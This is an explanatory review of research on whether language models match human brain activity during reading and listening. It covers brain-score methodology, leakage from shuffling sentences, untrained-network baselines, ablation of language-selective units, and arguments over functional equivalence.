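Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested this possibility in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, using three sets of reading times and two sets of fMRI recordings. They first compared 25 trained models and found the usual result, that larger models predict the data better, on three of the five datasets, including the passages that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They then tested untrained versions of Pythia, a family of language models. An untrained model's parameters are random, so it has learned nothing about language. Yet larger untrained models predicted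 the data better than smaller ones on four of the five datasets.

The trained models still did better than the untrained ones overall, but their advantage shrank as the models grew, and on most of the datasets it had disappeared by a few billion parameters. An untrained network can be useful to a regression because it mixes each token with the ones before it in thousands of random ways. Some of these mixtures will happen to track something that affects the brain's response, such as how far into a passage a sentence comes, and a larger network provides more mixtures.

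The length of the lists can't explain everything. When Schrimpf and colleagues gave each word a random list as long as GPT-2 XL's, unaffected by the surrounding words, the average brain score was below 15%, compared with about 51% for an untrained GPT-2 XL. The team that worked with epilepsy patients shortened every model's lists to the same length, and the larger models still did better, though all the correlations fell considerably. However, Lin and colleagues cite a study by Badr AlKhamissi and others that selected the same number of units from each model and found no trend in either direction.

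Surprisal avoids the problem because it is a single number per word, regardless of the model's size. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that the trend reverses with surprisal. The same reversal occurs with reading times.

The case that larger models are more like the brain is therefore weak, at least above a few billion parameters. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing every trained model with an untrained version of itself. That comparison would be a sensible minimum for any claim that a new model matches the brain better because of what it has learned.

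### Why a brain score isn't a measure of ability

A model can have a brain score of 100% without having full human language ability. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, reached that score on two of the three datasets, but Schrimpf and colleagues wrote that language models were "far from human-level performance in the hardest problem of language understanding". Later models can do far more than GPT-2 XL, but on those two datasets they can score higher than it only through errors in the estimated ceiling.

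Brain scores don't even rank models by ability. Schrimpf and colleagues tested their models on tasks from GLUE, including the one on grammar. The models that did better on these tasks didn't have higher brain scores, so the scores wouldn't have helped someone choose a model to check grammar. The researchers had adapted the models to each task only slightly, though, so the test may have missed some of what the models could do.

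In an encoding study, participants read or listen, and the brain score doesn't depend on how well they understand. The model doesn't have to answer a question or write a sentence. It gets a high score if its internal activity contains information that lets a regression predict how a voxel's signal will rise and fall. Similarly, the noise of a football crowd could predict very accurately when the home team scores, but that wouldn't mean the crowd has any of the team's ability to play football.

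The percentage can be useful as a measure of prediction. In the study where five people read 1,000 sentences, the researchers used their encoding model to choose new sentences that should raise or lower the language network's response. When people read them, the new sentences nearly doubled the response or almost completely suppressed it. Choosing these sentences depended on how well GPT-2 XL predicted the brain's response, not on how well it could use language.

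## How much of the match with brain recordings comes from language?

A person reading in a scanner does more than process language. She may grow tired towards the end of a passage, pay more attention when a new topic begins, and spend longer moving her eyes over a long sentence than a short one. These changes can all affect the recordings, and some follow the text closely enough for a language model's internal activity to predict them. A brain score doesn't separate these effects from the processing of words and meanings, so a model could score 100% for reasons that have little to do with language.

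Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues examined this possibility in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), using the three datasets behind the "up to 100%" result of Schrimpf and colleagues. Much the same team later extended the analysis to 45 models and reported the final results in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026).

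### How shuffling leaks information

Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled the sentences before setting a fifth of them aside for testing, so most passages had sentences in both the training data and the test data. If a test sentence came from a four-sentence passage, there was a better than 99% chance that at least one of the other three sentences was in the training data.

That is a problem because recordings made close together resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. The blood-oxygen signal in fMRI takes several seconds to rise and fall, and sentences within a passage began only eight seconds apart. A reader's alertness also changes slowly.

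Suppose a four-sentence passage about beekeeping bores a reader, and one of her voxels responds weakly to every sentence. If three of the sentences are in the training data, the regression can predict a weak response to the fourth from any information that links it to the other three. A language model's activity provides this information because the model processes each sentence together with the earlier ones, which makes its activity similar throughout a passage. The prediction will be good even if none of the model's activity that concerns bees has a counterpart in the reader's brain.

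Researchers can prevent this by putting each whole passage in either the training data or the test data. The training data then contain nothing about how bored the reader was during a test passage.

### A model with no words in it

To find out how much the leak mattered, the team built a model with no linguistic content. It represents each sentence by a list of numbers, one for each sentence in the experiment. The sentence's own number is the largest, its neighbours in the passage get smaller numbers, and all other sentences get zero. For the second sentence of a four-sentence passage, the numbers for the passage's four sentences might be 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The lists show only which sentences were close together in time, so a regression that uses them can predict the response to a test sentence only by blending the responses to its neighbours.

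On shuffled data, the wordless model predicted the passage recordings better than GPT-2 XL did. Feghhi and colleagues calculated that it accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the first of the dataset's two experiments and 62.7% in the second. Hadidi and colleagues combined the two experiments and reported over 80%. For the other two datasets, they reported over 50% for the electrode recordings of people reading sentences and nearly 100% for the story recordings. GPT-2 XL wasn't significantly better than the wordless model on any of the three datasets.

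When the researchers kept passages whole, the wordless model's score dropped to zero, as its design guarantees. GPT-2 XL's score also dropped but stayed above zero.

Sentences in a passage share a topic as well as being close together in time, so a blend of the responses to neighbouring sentences will include some of the brain's response to the topic. The 80% therefore doesn't measure how much of the match was non-linguistic. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets can't separate the effects of topic and timing. Their result shows that a high score on shuffled data isn't evidence of a linguistic match, because a model without words also gets a high score.

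Shuffling also distorted comparisons between models and between parts of a model. For the passages, GPT-2 XL's first and last layers scored highest on shuffled data, while its middle layers scored highest on unshuffled data. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported a relationship between how well models predict the next word and their brain scores. On unshuffled data, this relationship depended on two simple models that give a word the same list of numbers in every context. Without them, it was no longer significant on any of the three datasets.

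These problems don't affect the whole field. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found shuffling in only one. They add that studies with more data and longer, more natural stories often find higher brain scores for models that predict words better.

### Why untrained networks scored well

The untrained GPT-2 XL had an average brain score of about 51%, so Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer design might make a network's computations brain-like even before training. Feghhi and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that an untrained network still carries information about how long a sentence is and where it comes in the passage.

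Sentence length affects the numbers taken from the network because a step in its first layer shrinks negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Numbers that averaged zero before this step average slightly more than zero after it. The researchers added up the numbers for all the tokens in a sentence, so a sentence of 20 tokens tended to have a larger total than one of 10.

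GPT-2 encodes each token's position in the text by adding a list of numbers specific to that position. In an untrained network these lists are random, but they are the same for every passage. The network's representation of the third sentence of a passage about beekeeping therefore resembles its representation of the third sentence of one about volcanoes.

On unshuffled data, length and position accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained network explained in the first passage experiment and 100% in the second. Hadidi and colleagues found that simple features accounted for more than 98% on all three datasets, using word position for the single sentences, and position and word rate for the stories. Adding the untrained network to these features didn't significantly improve the prediction for any voxel, electrode or region. So the 51% isn't evidence that transformers are built like brains. Length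 and position may also partly explain why Lin and colleagues found that larger untrained networks predicted fMRI recordings better than smaller ones.

### What was left for the trained network

A trained network contains the same information about length and position, along with what it has learned about language. To separate the two, Feghhi and colleagues started with length and position and added more complex features one at a time. At each step, they calculated how much of GPT-2 XL's match without shuffling the features could account for together. The table shows how much each step added.

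| Features, in the order added | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Meanings of the separate words | 42% | 29% |
| Which sense of a word applies | 5% | 2% |
| Sentence structure | 4% | 5% |
| Not accounted for by any of these | 10% | 2% |

For the second row, the researchers replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for, then used one fixed list of numbers for each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. The third row distinguishes, for example, a mouse that eats cheese from one that moves a cursor. For the fourth row, they averaged GPT-2 XL's activity over 100 sentences with the same structure but different content words.

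The second, third and fourth rows are clearly linguistic, and word meaning makes up most of them. Features that depend on context, which distinguish GPT-2 XL from a list of word meanings, add little. Hadidi and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler set of word meanings. Combined with length and position, these word meanings accounted for over 85% of GPT-2 XL's match on the passages, and adding GPT-2 XL significantly improved the predictions for only 3.4% of voxels.

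The percentages depend on the order of the steps, and a different order would have given language a larger share. Length and position came first, so anything that they and word meaning could both explain was counted as theirs. This overlap is large, since length and position can account for about 55% of what the simpler word meanings explain on their own.

Word position may also reflect linguistic processing. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises from the first word of a sentence to the last. The first researchers to describe this pattern attributed it to the reader building up the sentence's meaning. Hadidi and colleagues therefore leave open whether position predicts the brain's response because the brain tracks position, because the content changes with position, or both.

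Small datasets put GPT-2 XL at a disadvantage too. The two passage experiments had nine and six participants, and used 627 sentences in total. With that little data, a regression with 1,600 noisy predictors can easily do worse than one with a handful, even if the 1,600 contain more information about the brain.

### Prediction or generally useful features?

The linguistic part of the match still needs an explanation. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth tested their idea that this part comes from generally useful features of language, not from the brain and the model sharing the objective of predicting words.

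They recorded brain activity in five people as each listened to about five hours of podcast stories, and tested their encoding models on a story not used for fitting. They compared 97 sets of features from the layers of language models, from translation systems and from programs for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. The sets that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.85. The relationship that disappeared from the passages was therefore strong in this larger dataset.

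Antonello and Huth then measured how useful each set was in general by how well it could reconstruct the other sets. This measure had a correlation of 0.86 with brain prediction, so it explained the results at least as well. They also measured how well each set could reconstruct the features of a system that translates English into German, and this had a correlation of 0.78 with brain prediction. If a high correlation showed what the brain is trying to do, the translation result would suggest that the five listeners were listening to English in order to translate it into German, although none of them spoke fluent German.

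A second test used only GPT-2. Its later layers are better for predicting the next word, so if the brain computes such predictions, the last layer should explain some brain activity that no earlier layer explains. In the smallest GPT-2, the ninth of the twelve layers predicted brain activity best. Adding the twelfth layer didn't improve that prediction anywhere in the cortex.

Antonello and Huth leave open the possibility that the brain makes predictions. fMRI may be too slow to show them, and the brain might predict ideas instead of particular words. They consider the theory that it predicts ideas plausible but too vague to test, and ask its supporters to state what result would count against it.

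### Brain activity before a word is heard

Electrodes on the surface of the brain are fast enough to separate activity before a word from activity after it. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a half-hour podcast. Nobody asked the patients to guess upcoming words, but the researchers could use a word's identity to predict brain activity that occurred up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began to say it.

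The activity might have reflected the previous word, because "peanut" is statistically related to "butter" whether or not the listener predicts anything. Goldstein and colleagues therefore replaced each word's list of numbers with a random one, which removes similarities in meaning between neighbouring words, and dropped pairs of words that occurred more than once. The effect remained after these changes. They also found that adding the next word improved predictions of the activity that already used the previous word.

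The researchers' best evidence comes from words that GPT-2 guessed wrongly. After the podcast's words "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2's first guess was "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". Across such cases, brain activity matched GPT-2's wrong guess before the word was spoken and the actual word afterward. The results were similar when the researchers used people's guesses instead.

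Antonello and Huth knew of this evidence but were not convinced. They argue that information about the next word may be a by-product of something the brain computes for another purpose. A listener who has understood "our story begins deep in the" is already thinking of a large natural place, and that thought contains some information about "ocean" whether or not the brain is trying to guess the next word.

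The electrode study gives good evidence that the brain holds information about likely words before they come, and the wrong guesses show that this information doesn't come from the word itself. The study is weaker evidence that prediction is the brain's aim, because understanding the context could produce the same pattern. Both explanations attribute the match to language, but they differ over what the brain uses the information for.

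### *The Little Prince* in three languages

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the match in the differences between a model's layers. They used fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. The recordings were split into nine runs of about ten minutes, and the researchers always tested on a whole run, which avoids the leak from shuffling.

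The researchers' main model was a multilingual version of BERT. It predicted activity in many of the same brain regions in all three languages, which suggests that the match doesn't come from some quirk of English. They then asked whether the layers that best predicted brain activity were the ones that best predicted words or the ones that compressed information most. They measured word prediction by surprisal, and compression by roughly how many independent numbers are needed to describe the words' positions within a layer.

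Neither surprisal nor the number of independent dimensions followed the brain scores. Surprisal fell from layer to layer and dropped sharply at the last one, while the number of dimensions peaked at the tenth of the twelve layers. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither measure explains why some layers match the brain better than others, though both brains and models might still predict and compress. The comparison is a limited test of the brain's predictions because BERT fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it, while a listener has heard only the words before it.

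The study also gives a second estimate of how much context matters. FastText, which assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, predicted brain activity at least as well overall as BERT's last layer. But in English, the last layer improved on BERT's own context-free input in 46 of 416 brain regions, and the input added nothing to the last layer in any region. Context therefore contributes a little for this story, which has simple grammar and a mostly linear plot.

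### A high score without the brain

In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained three small language models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the 627 sentences from the passage experiments. The training aimed both to improve the models' text prediction and to make their internal activity more like the fMRI recordings.

He scored the likeness from 0 to 1 by whether sentences that were close together in one set of data were also close together in the other. Training raised the smallest model's score from 0.10 to 0.34. Comparing one half of the participants with the other gave 0.54. By itself, the trained model's score would look like 62% of the highest reliable score.

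Rahbar then repeated the training with the recordings assigned to the wrong sentences, and again with random noise in their place. He still tested the finished models against the correctly matched recordings, and the smallest model scored 0.31 both times. Across the three model sizes, training on mismatched recordings or noise still produced 83% to 92% of the original score. The part of the score that required the correct recordings was reliably above zero but was only 5% to 13% of the ceiling.

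This is partly because unrelated data don't score zero on this measure. Rahbar reduced the recordings to 128 independent patterns across 627 sentences. Two unrelated datasets of that size score about 128/627, or 0.20, and keeping 256 patterns would raise this to 0.41. A reader who assumes a baseline of zero will therefore overestimate the similarity.

Rahbar's study is a single-author preprint, and he scored the models on the same sentences he had trained them on. The result also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary brain scores, because in an encoding study the language model never trains on the recordings and the regression has to predict responses to new sentences. If the recordings in such a study were assigned to the wrong sentences, the score should fall to about zero, as long as the study had avoided the leak. Rahbar's figures are a warning about one kind of similarity measure,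 and a good reason to report the score for a broken target.

### Models trained on proteins

If the match came only from general properties of neural networks, a network trained on something other than language should show it too. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) tested this with recordings of six people reading the 243 sentences of the second passage experiment. It compared 19 models trained on text with three models of similar design that also learned by filling in gaps, but in protein data. The match disappeared with the protein models.

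That is useful evidence against the idea that any trained transformer can match brain recordings. But it is hard to reconcile with the results from untrained networks, because a protein model should also carry information about length and position, which alone can predict some of the brain's response. One possible reason is that Parra represented a sentence in gap-filling models by a single summary token, which may carry less information about length than a total over all the tokens.

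Parra also removed word-order information from the text-trained models, and their brain scores fell by up to 0.4. He interprets this as a sign that sentence structure matters. But the same change removes information about position, so we would also expect the drop if position accounted for much of the match.

Parra's highest brain score for a text-trained model is 0.65, or 65% of the noise ceiling, but the leak from shuffling may have raised it. He says he divided the sentences into five groups for testing, but not whether he kept each passage in one group. If he split passages, his scores for text-trained models would include the leak.

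The electrode study gives stronger support for a linguistic match. GPT-2's numbers for a word depend on the words before it, so "monkey" has different numbers each time it occurs in the podcast. When Goldstein and colleagues swapped the numbers between occurrences of the same word, their predictions of brain activity became substantially worse. Swapping doesn't change the word or its dictionary meaning, so the loss must come from what GPT-2 had encoded about the context. GPT-2's numbers also gave significant predictions at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, compared with 160 for fixed word meanings.

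### The linguistic share of the original 100%

The breakdown by Feghhi and colleagues allows a rough estimate for the passages, which produced the best-known 100%. Length and position leave 61% of GPT-2 XL's unshuffled match unexplained in the first experiment and 39% in the second. But the unshuffled match is much smaller than the original. GPT-2 XL explained 3.2% and 3.7% of the recorded variance in the two experiments, whereas the original correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about 10%.

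The linguistic part is therefore about 1.9% of the recorded variance in the first experiment and 1.5% in the second, or between a seventh and a fifth of the original match. Brain scores are ratios of correlations, not of variance, so a score of 100% would fall to about 40% if only the linguistic part were counted.

This probably underestimates language's contribution. The 3.2% and 3.7% come from a stricter measure than squared correlation, since it also penalises predictions that are too large or too small. The analysis also attributed to length and position everything that they and word meaning could both explain. Better recordings could raise the figure, but results on shuffled data can't justify a higher one, because a model with no information about words does just as well on that data.

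The other two datasets leave less for language to explain. For the single sentences, which people read while electrodes recorded their brain activity, word position alone accounts for over 80% of GPT-2 XL's unshuffled match, though some of that may reflect the reader building up the sentence's meaning. For the stories, where the original score was 32%, GPT-2 XL's unshuffled predictions explain so little of the brain recordings that there is hardly any match to divide between language and other factors.

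## Would equal performance or matching activity show the same function?

Better recordings might show that a language model predicts all of the language network's predictable activity, and newer models might match people on every language test. Even then, whether a model does what the language network does would depend on what one means by doing the same thing.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for explaining any system that processes information. The computational level is what the system works out, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and the implementational level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Tikeng Notsawo et al., 2024) applies these levels to language models and brains.

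Suppose Ann and Ben each add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and get 5,050. At the computational level, they did the same thing. But Ann added the numbers one at a time, while Ben used the formula n(n + 1)/2, so their algorithms differ. Whether they used pencils or calculators is a matter of implementation.

Test scores and written answers are evidence about the computational level. Brains and models differ at the implementational level, since brains are made of living cells and models run on silicon chips. Tosato and colleagues treat internal activity as evidence mainly about the computational level, although it looks like evidence about the procedure, because it shows which intermediate results a system reaches but not how it gets from one to the next.

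If Ann and Ben each write down the total after every number, their notes will be identical (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), even though Ann adds the next number to her last total and Ben applies his formula afresh each time. Comparing their notes would never reveal this difference. But if someone secretly changed the 6 to a 7 on both sheets, all of Ann's later totals would be too high by one, and Ben's would still be right.

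A network's internal activity can correlate with brain recordings even if the network doesn't follow the brain's procedure. GPT models show this correlation, but so do BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a gap, and older recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry forward a running memory. Tosato and colleagues report no clear agreement on which correlates best. These networks don't all follow the same procedure, so they can't all be following the brain's.

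### Cannell's case for equivalence

In an exchange with Steven Byrnes about the brain's computing power, Jacob Cannell argued that language models and linguistic cortex end up performing mostly the same computations on very different hardware. He reasoned that "the task itself determines the solution", and that linguistic cortex almost certainly learns in a similar way to language models, which learn by predicting words. He described the brain's version as a larger and sparser form of the same circuit. He limited the claim to linguistic cortex.

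Biologists reason similarly about traits that evolved more than once. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of echolocation, which bats and whales evolved separately, presumably because it solves a problem they share. Predicting words also places certain requirements on any learner. To expect "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", for example, a system has to register somehow that "keys" is plural.

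To choose the right verb form after "keys," a system must find out whether the subject is singular or plural, but it can do so in more than one way. A listener has to remember that "keys" was plural until the verb arrives, because the sound of the word has gone. A transformer can still access the word itself when it needs to.

Cannell's other premises are less well supported. The brain holds information about likely upcoming words, but that doesn't show that it learns by predicting them. He quoted several brain studies as evidence that the computations match, including the one by Schrimpf and colleagues, but its scores later proved to depend partly on shuffled data. Another study reported that the order of GPT-2 XL's layers matched the order in which activity unfolded in language areas. It also found that surprising words were followed by additional brain activity, which had no counterpart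 in the model.

Cannell called the equivalence uncontroversial. Byrnes replied with a list of researchers he was fairly sure would reject it, including Josh Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker, and Cannell admitted that "uncontroversial" was a little tongue-in-cheek. Mahowald and colleagues are more cautious. They think the success of encoding models shows at least some correspondence between language models and the language network, but they don't claim it is one-to-one.

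### Byrnes's imaginary vision scientists

Byrnes answered the argument from brain recordings with a thought experiment. He asked readers to suppose, though he doesn't believe it, that the visual cortex is literally a convolutional network, which reuses one small set of parameters on every patch of an image. In the thought experiment, scientists know only fully connected networks, in which every unit has its own connection to every unit in the next layer.

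These scientists would train a fully connected network on images and compare it with the brain. They would find similar features in similar layers, and many would wrongly claim that visual cortex is a fully connected network. The network would differ from the brain in a few ways, such as how many images it needed to learn from and how it handled very unusual ones, but many experiments would not detect these differences.

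The story shows that a correlation of this kind can appear when the procedures differ, so the correlation can't establish that they are the same. The story doesn't show that language models and linguistic cortex do differ. Byrnes's scientists would be right about what visual cortex computes but wrong about its design. A convolutional network is equivalent to a fully connected one in which most connections have a strength of zero and the others share their values, so both designs can turn the same image into the same answer.

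Cannell could accept the same verdict for language, since he already says that the brain's circuit has a different form. But the scientists' mistake would lead them to wrong predictions about learning, and there is a comparable discrepancy in language, where models need far more text than a child hears. Cannell proposed a difference in size to explain this, but Byrnes's example is a reason to consider a difference in design as well.

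Byrnes also referred readers to a critique by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, which deals mainly with networks that recognise images. They object that most comparisons use collections of natural images, where many features occur together, so a network can predict brain activity or human answers from features that people ignore. They want experiments that change one thing at a time to test a specific hypothesis. For example, people and many networks both name ordinary photographs correctly, but when researchers give a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, people usually call it a cat and these networks call it an elephant.

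This demand is reasonable, and some language research already meets it with controlled tests, such as sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature and nested sentences that slow readers down more than models' surprisal predicts. But controlled inputs show only how a system responds. To learn which parts of the system produce a response, researchers have to change the system itself, as in the example of Ann's and Ben's totals.

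### Removing a model's language units

Neuroscientists have long studied the effects of strokes to learn which parts of the brain language depends on. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with language models. They first used a localizer, a test neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They ran it on 18 models, using 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, each 12 items long. They treated each number that a layer passes on as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in one of Meta's Llama models, and selected the units whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences than for non-words.

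The researchers then disabled these units in ten of the models. Disabling the top 0.125%, or about 164 units in the Llama model, lowered scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians consider a large effect. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units lowered scores by 0.1 standard deviations. With the top 1% disabled, a model from Mistral continued "The quick brown fox" with "fool" over and over. With a random 1% disabled instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog", though one other model wrote "lamb" instead of "dog".

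The selected units also resembled the language network in what they responded to. They were most active for sentences, less active for scrambled words or for sentences built from invented words, and least active for scrambled invented words. They responded more to English than to equations or computer code. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used only a small number of units to predict brain recordings, the selected units did better than random ones, but the advantage disappeared when they used more.

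This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the models use these units for language. But Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that setting a unit to zero, a common way of disabling it, can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Performance may then drop because of this disruption, not because the unit served a particular function. Disabling random units for comparison only partly controls for this, since units chosen for their strong responses may cause more disruption than average.

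The similarity to the brain was also incomplete. The same team looked for units for difficult reasoning and for thinking about other minds, using versions of the localizers for those brain networks. Disabling the units they found had the expected selective effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for other minds. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, but a model that has lost its language units can't do any task given in words, because it no longer understands the question. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore write that the brain's separation of language from other abilities is "not evident in LLMs".

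### Partial separation in larger models

Han and colleagues found a much clearer separation a year later. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, larger than any in the earlier study, and 46 tasks in four areas. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated which neurons mattered most to the difference. They then replaced the activity of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with the activity produced by the other question in a pair, and measured the effect on all the other tasks.

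| Neurons disturbed | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same area | Loss of accuracy on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Reasoning about physical objects | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Reasoning about people | 7.9% | 2.0% |

After the researchers disturbed language neurons, the models mostly still reasoned correctly but made grammatical mistakes. After they disturbed the neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. These results resemble the effects of brain damage in people more closely than the earlier study's results did.

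Swapping in activity from a nearly identical question may explain part of the difference, because this less disruptive method leaves most of what a neuron normally does intact and the model can still read the question. But Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average activity, so the choice of neurons or the size of the models probably matters too. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else.

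Even in the larger models, the separation is a matter of degree. The most important neurons for two tasks in the same area overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different areas. Hanna and colleagues had earlier looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections with which a model can still do a task, across five models and ten tasks. Circuits for formal tasks (grammar and word meaning) overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks (reasoning and factual knowledge), but they also overlapped little with each other, so there was no single formal language network like the one in the brain. But a circuit for one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, so formal circuits may share something that the overlap doesn't capture.

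How much different parts of grammar share the same units in a model may depend on which parts researchers compare. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used the localizer approach on 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They found that different kinds of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, relied on the same units.

Han and colleagues propose that separating skills protects a system from interference, because learning one skill is less likely to spoil another if the two use different neurons. If so, brains and models could have developed similar divisions for the same reason. But a similar division of labour doesn't imply similar work within each part. Two companies may both have an accounts department and keep their books in different ways. Han and colleagues also assigned tasks to brain areas based on general knowledge of the brain's networks, and many of the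 tasks haven't been tried on people in a scanner.

Researchers would need to compare the effects of damage in much more detail to tell whether models and brains use the same procedures. Tosato and colleagues suggest that comparable effects of perturbation in models and brains would point to the same algorithm, but broad similarities are too easy to find. The patient whom the surgeon Paul Broca made famous in 1861 could say little except "tan", and a damaged model repeats "fool". This similarity doesn't show that they used the same procedure for speaking. It would be stronger evidence if people with aphasia and damaged models lost the same kinds of sentences in the same order.

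### Models trained to mismatch the brain

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) further trained small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to predict text while making their internal activity as useless as possible for predicting brain recordings. The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel and six people reading stories from a radio programme.

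This kind of training could damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained a second set of models in the same way but put the scans in the wrong order, so that the scans no longer matched the text. They compared the two sets only where the first had become significantly worse at predicting brain activity and the two didn't differ significantly at predicting text. For BERT and the Harry Potter recordings, both conditions held for six of the eight participants.

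They then gave both sets of models more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. The tests use a small added classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activity. Overall, the mismatched models did significantly worse. The drop in performance was clear for BERT and Llama, but fell just short of significance for GPT-2 with the Harry Potter recordings (p = 0.055). With the radio stories, GPT-2's results were inconsistent, and the training had also reduced its match with the brain by less.

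Merlin and Toneva also trained models to match the brain better. These models did better than the ones trained on misordered scans in every setting, but in some settings the original models, without this extra training, did best.

They conclude that matching the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A more modest reading fits the results equally well. The brain responds to the meanings and grammatical roles of words, so removing whatever in a model predicts those responses also removes information about meanings and roles, which is what the tests measure. Similarly, if someone erased everything on a street map that helps predict where taxis go, they would erase the main roads. The map would become less useful to drivers, but this wouldn't show that a map works like a taxi.

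Even on this reading, the experiment shows something that encoding studies can't, which is that at least part of what models share with brain recordings is information about language. It does this while controlling for the damage caused by the training. It also counts against a strict version of Cannell's argument, because two models can predict text about equally well while one matches the brain much better than the other. Success at the task therefore doesn't determine a model's internal activity. Cannell could reply that the researchers had to force the mismatch and that ordinary training might never produce it.

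### The match over the course of training

If a brain match measured how much of human language ability a model had acquired, it should keep rising as the model learns. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested this with Pythia models of eight sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used 34 copies saved at different points in training, from untrained to fully trained on about 300 billion tokens. They predicted brain activity from 128 language-selective units in every model, and tested the predictions on whole stories or topics that were not used in the fitting.

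The match hardly changed over roughly the first 128 million tokens. It then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level or declined slightly for the remaining 290 billion. The pattern was much the same in models of very different sizes.

Scores on two tests of grammar, or formal competence, followed a similar course to the match with brain activity, levelling off at about 4 billion training tokens. Scores on six tests of functional competence, which covers world knowledge and everyday reasoning, improved later and kept improving after the match had levelled off. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the match followed formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence. They conclude that the language network mainly encodes the structure of language, and that models develop abilities beyond it as they learn other things.

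This fits the network's selectivity for language. But two quantities that both rise early and then level off will correlate whether or not one causes the other. A model's vocabulary might well follow the same curve. The curves therefore don't establish that formal competence drives the match. The evidence also comes only from recordings of people reading or hearing English, and from models much smaller than today's.

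### Is a model a fraction of the language network?

If the brain match were the fraction of the language network that a model has acquired, the Pythia results would mean that a model had its full fraction after less than 3% of its training. Nothing it learned about the world afterwards would add to that fraction. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that untrained models reached about half the match of trained ones, even with whole topics held out, so a model would have about half its fraction before it had learned anything.

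The fraction would also depend on which kind of human data researchers used. Late in the training of the larger Pythia models, the copies that matched brain recordings better tended to match people's reading times worse. A developer who wanted a more humanlike model would have to choose which of the two to match.

The evidence suggests that a model and the language network partly overlap, whereas a fraction assumes that the model is an incomplete copy of the network. A trained model contains facts and methods of reasoning that the language network doesn't seem to hold. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that even the best matches remained below the noise ceiling, so the network's responses also contain something that these models don't predict. Further training on text improved the models' reasoning without closing that gap.

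Comparing the human language network with only a model's language units would be fairer, but it still wouldn't produce a fraction by size. The researchers set the size of a model's "language network" themselves by choosing to take the top 1%, the top 0.125% or the top 128 units. A damage test wouldn't produce a fraction by size either. If disabling a set of units lowers a model's grammar score by a fifth, the model needs those units for a fifth of its score, but that doesn't measure how much of a human language network they amount to.
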